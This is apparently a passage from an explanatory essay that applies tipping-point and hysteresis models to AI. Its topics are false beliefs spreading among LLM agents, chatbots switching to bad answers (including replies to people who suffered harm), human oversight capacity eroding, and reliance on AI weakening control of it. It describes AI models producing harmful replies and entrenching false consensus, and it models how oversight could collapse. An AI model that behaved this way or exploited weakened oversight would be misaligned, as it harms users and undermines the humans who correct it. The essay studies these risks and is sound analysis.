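| Plausible | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.065 |
| Borderline | 0.096 | 0.159 | 0.080 |
| Implausible | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.248 |

If only the permanent believers held the belief before the jump, the areas in the first column correspond to jumps when permanent believers made up roughly 7%, 10% and 30% of the agents. An implausible belief was therefore harder to establish, but the agents held on to it just as firmly. Agents running on the larger model accepted the plausible claim so readily that there was no gap between the paths.

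With no permanent believers, the population could stay at no belief or at full belief, depending on its history. This is good evidence of two stable states, but the experiment did not find a threshold for returning to no belief. The share of permanent believers can't fall below zero, so the jump to full belief was one-way. Adding permanent disbelievers could show how much opposing pressure would end the consensus.

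The size of the loop is less certain than its existence. If agents hardly ever give up a belief, a small chance of adopting it at each step accumulates. An agent with a 1% chance per step has an 18% chance of adopting the belief within 20 steps, the length of these runs, and an 87% chance within 200. A slower sweep might therefore have produced the jump at a lower pressure.

A separate experiment started with 15% of the agents believing a claim and varied its plausibility by changing the temperature it stated. At intermediate plausibility, some runs ended with nearly everyone believing the claim and others with few believers. The researchers call this transition "saddle-node-like", but the agents couldn't abandon a belief, and each run had a different random network and different initial believers. Differences between networks could produce this split. The researchers found that network structure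 matters, since a claim reached 67% of agents on average in tightly clustered networks and 43% in random ones.

Part of the mechanism was also written into the prompts. In the standard prompt, the agent was told that it tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, and agents told to be highly sceptical never adopted any claim. Believers kept their belief partly because each new prompt included a reminder of it. An operator could have ended the consensus by deleting that reminder. This would be harder in a deployed system whose agents had already written the belief into shared documents or code.

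Both models were small, and the claims were forecasts that the agents couldn't check. Banerjee and Moghaddas acknowledge that factual or moral claims may behave differently. Agents that can look up the weather, or argue with one another instead of counting votes, might also correct a false belief that these agents kept.

### When a chatbot's next answer turns bad

Physicists have also used "tipping point" for the moment when a chatbot's answers switch from good to bad. In October 2026, Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported on a formula for predicting such switches.

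The formula, which Johnson and Huo (2026) set out in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, uses three lists of numbers taken from inside the model. C represents the conversation so far, B typical good answers, and D typical bad ones. The score is

x = C·(D − B),

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If x is negative, the next answer is good, and if x is positive, it is bad.

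Every answer becomes part of the conversation and so changes C. A long run of good answers pulls C towards B, and the score towards b = B·(D − B). If b is positive, the good answers themselves push the score towards the bad side. In one of Johnson and Huo's examples, the conversation before the first answer contributes about −0.51 to a weighted total that has the same sign as the score, and each good answer adds 0.15. The total is −0.05 after three good answers and 0.10 after four, so the fifth answer is bad.

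A long run of bad answers pulls the score towards d = D·(D − B), which is always larger than b. This leaves three possibilities.

| Signs | Answers that can continue indefinitely |
|---|---|
| b and d negative | Good only |
| b negative, d positive | Good or bad, depending on the conversation |
| b and d positive | Bad only |

The delayed switch from good to bad answers happens in the last case, where good answers were never a stable state. The conversation was only passing through them on its way to bad ones, so no stable state disappears. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, therefore describe the switch as the first crossing of a fixed boundary. The switch doesn't need random noise, because it also occurs when the model always picks its most likely next word.

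The middle case does have two stable states. If retraining slowly raised b through zero, the good state would reach the boundary and vanish. That would resemble the sharp corner in the Schmitt trigger more than a smooth fold, so recovery from disturbances might not slow beforehand. The published tests don't vary b in this way.

In Johnson and Huo (2026), *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, the formula correctly predicted whether the switch was immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases, covering seven models and questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Most switches are immediate, so always guessing "immediate" is a better baseline than a coin toss, which would do as well as the formula only about once in 9,000 attempts. In the earlier set of 18 cases, that guess would have been right 13 times (72%), compared with 16 for the formula. If the guess is right 72%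 of the time, it has about a 4% chance of being right in at least 19 of 21 cases.

Johnson and Huo also examined 207,443 chatbot replies in conversations with 19 people who had suffered harm. The share of earlier content that was bad was the best predictor of whether the next reply would be bad, while the length of the conversation hardly mattered. This is consistent with positive feedback, although conversations with someone in a persistent crisis might show the same correlation without any feedback.

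*Teacher Knows It Best* derives a fold, but in people's beliefs rather than in the behaviour of AI agents. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) model people whose sycophantic chatbots reinforce whatever they already believe. A few well-connected "teachers" move steadily towards the truth and pull the others along. If people's beliefs reinforce themselves strongly enough, a false belief remains a stable state until the teachers have moved far enough to eliminate that state.

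The fold requires

(a − g)/(2√(r₁r₂)) ≥ 1,

where a is the strength of self-reinforcement, g is the pull of the teachers, and r₁ and r₂ set the strength of the forces that limit extreme beliefs. With the default values printed for the main simulation (a = 1, r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.4), the left-hand side can't exceed 0.88. The average belief would then follow the teachers smoothly, without a fold. Ghosh and colleagues tested their equations only against simulations of the same model, so there is no evidence yet that real users' beliefs have this threshold.

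### Oversight that needs upkeep

Human control can weaken even if the AI's behaviour doesn't change, because its overseers may leave, lose practice or fall behind. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) treats oversight as a capacity that needs upkeep. Overseers must be able to recognise as wide a range of behaviour as the AI system shows.

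Let c be their capacity divided by the capacity needed, so that oversight is just sufficient at c = 1. If the capacity needed changes slowly, Li and Lu's equation becomes

dc/dt = I − (μ + γS)c, with S = 1/(1 + e^((c − 1)/κ)).

Here, I is the investment in oversight relative to the capacity needed. The rate μ covers ordinary losses, such as staff turnover and new versions of the AI. The term γS is extra erosion, which is close to zero when oversight is ample and close to γ when it falls far short. A small κ makes this erosion set in abruptly. Weaker oversight erodes faster, which creates positive feedback.

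Suppose that μ = 0.1 per year, γ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Investment, I | Final capacity, strong start | Final capacity, weak start | Dividing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.47 | none |
| 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | none |

The adequate state disappears at a fold when investment falls to 0.142. Capacity then falls from 1.31 to 0.48, and it recovers only if investment rises above 0.224. Rebuilding therefore takes 57% more investment than would have prevented the collapse.

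More capable AI can cause this collapse without any budget cut. Li and Lu measure the range of behaviour as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the size of the space of possible tasks and S is the share of it that the system can handle. If M is 1,000 and S rises from 10% to 100%, the range grows from 6.7 to 10.0 bits. A budget that gave an I of 0.21 then gives 0.14, just past the fold.

The extra erosion causes the fold. Li and Lu show that γ must exceed roughly 4μκ for a fold to occur, and in this example the exact threshold is 0.048. With weaker erosion, oversight still declines when investment falls, but it recovers along the same path when investment rises again.

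There is little evidence for erosion of this kind. Li and Lu cite the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave broadly, but that finding is about a model, not the people overseeing it. They also cite two randomised trials in which a single reviewer of a medical paper found only about 21% to 30% of the errors. At those rates, catching 95% of errors would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers, while four large open-source software projects averaged about 1.3 reviewers per change. These figures suggest that oversight is often thin, but they don't show that thin oversight decays faster. Li and Lu acknowledge that they haven't calibrated their model's parameters on real organisations or verified its claims on a real system.

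### A threshold in contract law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to override them. A client who buys AI-assisted work can't easily tell whether the provider's staff can do this. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) considers a provider who claims that they can and backs the claim by promising to pay if the work fails.

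The promised payment has to exceed the client's loss, because the client can't always prove a failure. If the client could normally prove 80% of failures, but checks the work with an AI that shares 40% of the first AI's errors, the client can prove only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of them. The payment then has to be at least 1/0.48, or about 2.1, times the loss.

Courts may refuse to enforce such a large payment unless it protects a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, they recognise the provider's human backup as such an interest only if the payments people expect courts to enforce are already large enough to make the promise work. Let m be the expected enforceable payment as a multiple of the loss, and F(m) the share of cases in which m is large enough. With Bauer's figures for England, expectations move towards

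1 + 3F(m).

If people expect 2, the promise works in 46% of cases, so the formula gives 2.4, and expectations keep rising until they reach 4. If people expect 1.6, the promise works in only about 8% of cases, so the formula gives 1.2, and expectations fall to 1, where courts enforce only compensation. Between these two starting points, expectations rise if they start above 1.77 and fall if they start below it.

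The control parameter is the average multiple that a promise needs in order to work, which Bauer puts at 2.13. It rises when failures become harder to prove. At 3.05, the state with generous enforcement disappears at a fold and m drops to 1. The other fold is at 1.66, but the parameter can't fall that far because that would require some failures to be provable with certainty, so the jump can't be reversed unless something else changes.

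A temporary loss of insurance can also tip the law. If providers could credibly promise only 1.5 times the loss, expectations would fall below the dividing point in the third period, and restoring the insurance after that would not raise them again. The law would recover if the insurance returned after one period, which is another example of a safe overshoot.

The fold depends on Bauer's assumption that courts protect human backup only where the market already certifies it. If courts recognised it in every case, m would be 4 whatever people expected. The generous state also can't exist if courts never enforce payments above 2.95 times the loss. Bauer took the figures from legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised human backup as an interest of this kind. The model is a conditional argument about contracts and has not been fitted to any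 deployed AI system.

### Why control might recover

People can decide to rebuild oversight, whereas a lake can't choose to recover. A regulator can require more inspectors, and a company can suspend an AI system until it has trained enough staff. In Bauer's model, a single appeal court ruling that raised expectations by more than 0.77 would move the law past the dividing point. Providers could also avoid the trap by writing their contracts differently, so Bauer concludes that it costs society no more than drafting those alternative contracts.

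Shortfalls can also attract investment, which is negative feedback. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, regulators grounded the aircraft and the US Congress tightened certification. In the oversight example, if investment automatically rises by more than 0.032 for every 0.1 drop in capacity, the folds disappear and oversight has one equilibrium at every basic budget.

But the extra investment has to arrive quickly. New inspectors need training, and an organisation may not notice the shortfall until something goes wrong. When capacity is close to the level needed, the erosion in the example makes small deviations grow at up to 0.32 per year. If investment takes more than about 3.1 years (1/0.32) to respond, it cannot stabilise oversight near that level, and capacity would swing up and down instead of settling.

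AI could make overseers more productive. Li and Lu hold this productivity constant, but point out that oversight might keep up indefinitely if AI auditing improved as fast as the systems it checks. That would depend partly on whether the auditing AI makes the same mistakes as the AI it audits. Such shared mistakes also weaken the promise in Bauer's model.

A company that reviews AI-written code could measure the erosion directly by planting known errors, reducing reviewing time in some teams and recording how quickly their detection rates fall. It could then restore the time in steps. If detection recovered at the same reviewing time at which it had declined, even when the company waited longer at each step, there would be no hysteresis. This test would answer the part of the earlier checklist that cannot be answered from either model.

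### How reliance could push oversight past its threshold

Oversight might also tip because something else has tipped first. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2015), in *Coupled catastrophes*, study two systems that each follow the cubic equation used earlier for the hysteresis loop, with the first acting on the second:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

dy/dt = b + y − y³ + σx.

These equations were meant for ecosystems, economies and political protests, but they can also illustrate how reliance on AI could affect oversight of it. Let x be society's reliance on AI, which can jump in the skill-erosion models, and let y be the weakness of oversight, so a high y means little control. The parameter b is the direct pressure on oversight, for example from staff shortages, and σ is how strongly reliance affects oversight.

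Oversight fails at a fold when b exceeds 0.385 − σx. With σ = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.44 just before reliance jumps, when x is −0.58. After the jump, x is 1.15 and the threshold is 0.27. If b is 0.30, oversight looks safe before the jump but has no adequate state after it, although the direct pressure on oversight hasn't changed.

Oversight would collapse only after a slow passage through the ghost of its old equilibrium, which takes about 14 time units in this example. During much of that time, reducing reliance could still prevent the collapse. Once oversight has settled in its failed state, recovery would require both bringing reliance back down and lowering b to about −0.27.

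A disturbance can also skip a system. Brummitt and colleagues add a third system that responds to the second, and find that a jump in the first can shift the second just enough to tip the third without tipping the second. For instance, a jump in reliance might slightly weaken a profession's skills, and this small loss might tip an inspection service already near its limit. With σ = 0.1 for both links and no direct pressure on the middle system, the third system tips this way only if its own pressure lies between about 0.479 and 0.488. Skipping a system therefore requires either strong links or a third system already very close to its threshold.

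Greater reliance on AI could also improve oversight by giving overseers better tools. In that case σ is negative, and a jump in reliance makes oversight safer. At σ = −0.1, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Nobody has measured this effect. Reliance may weaken oversight in a hospital where AI replaces the practice doctors need to check its work, but strengthen it in a software company where AI finds errors that reviewers would miss.
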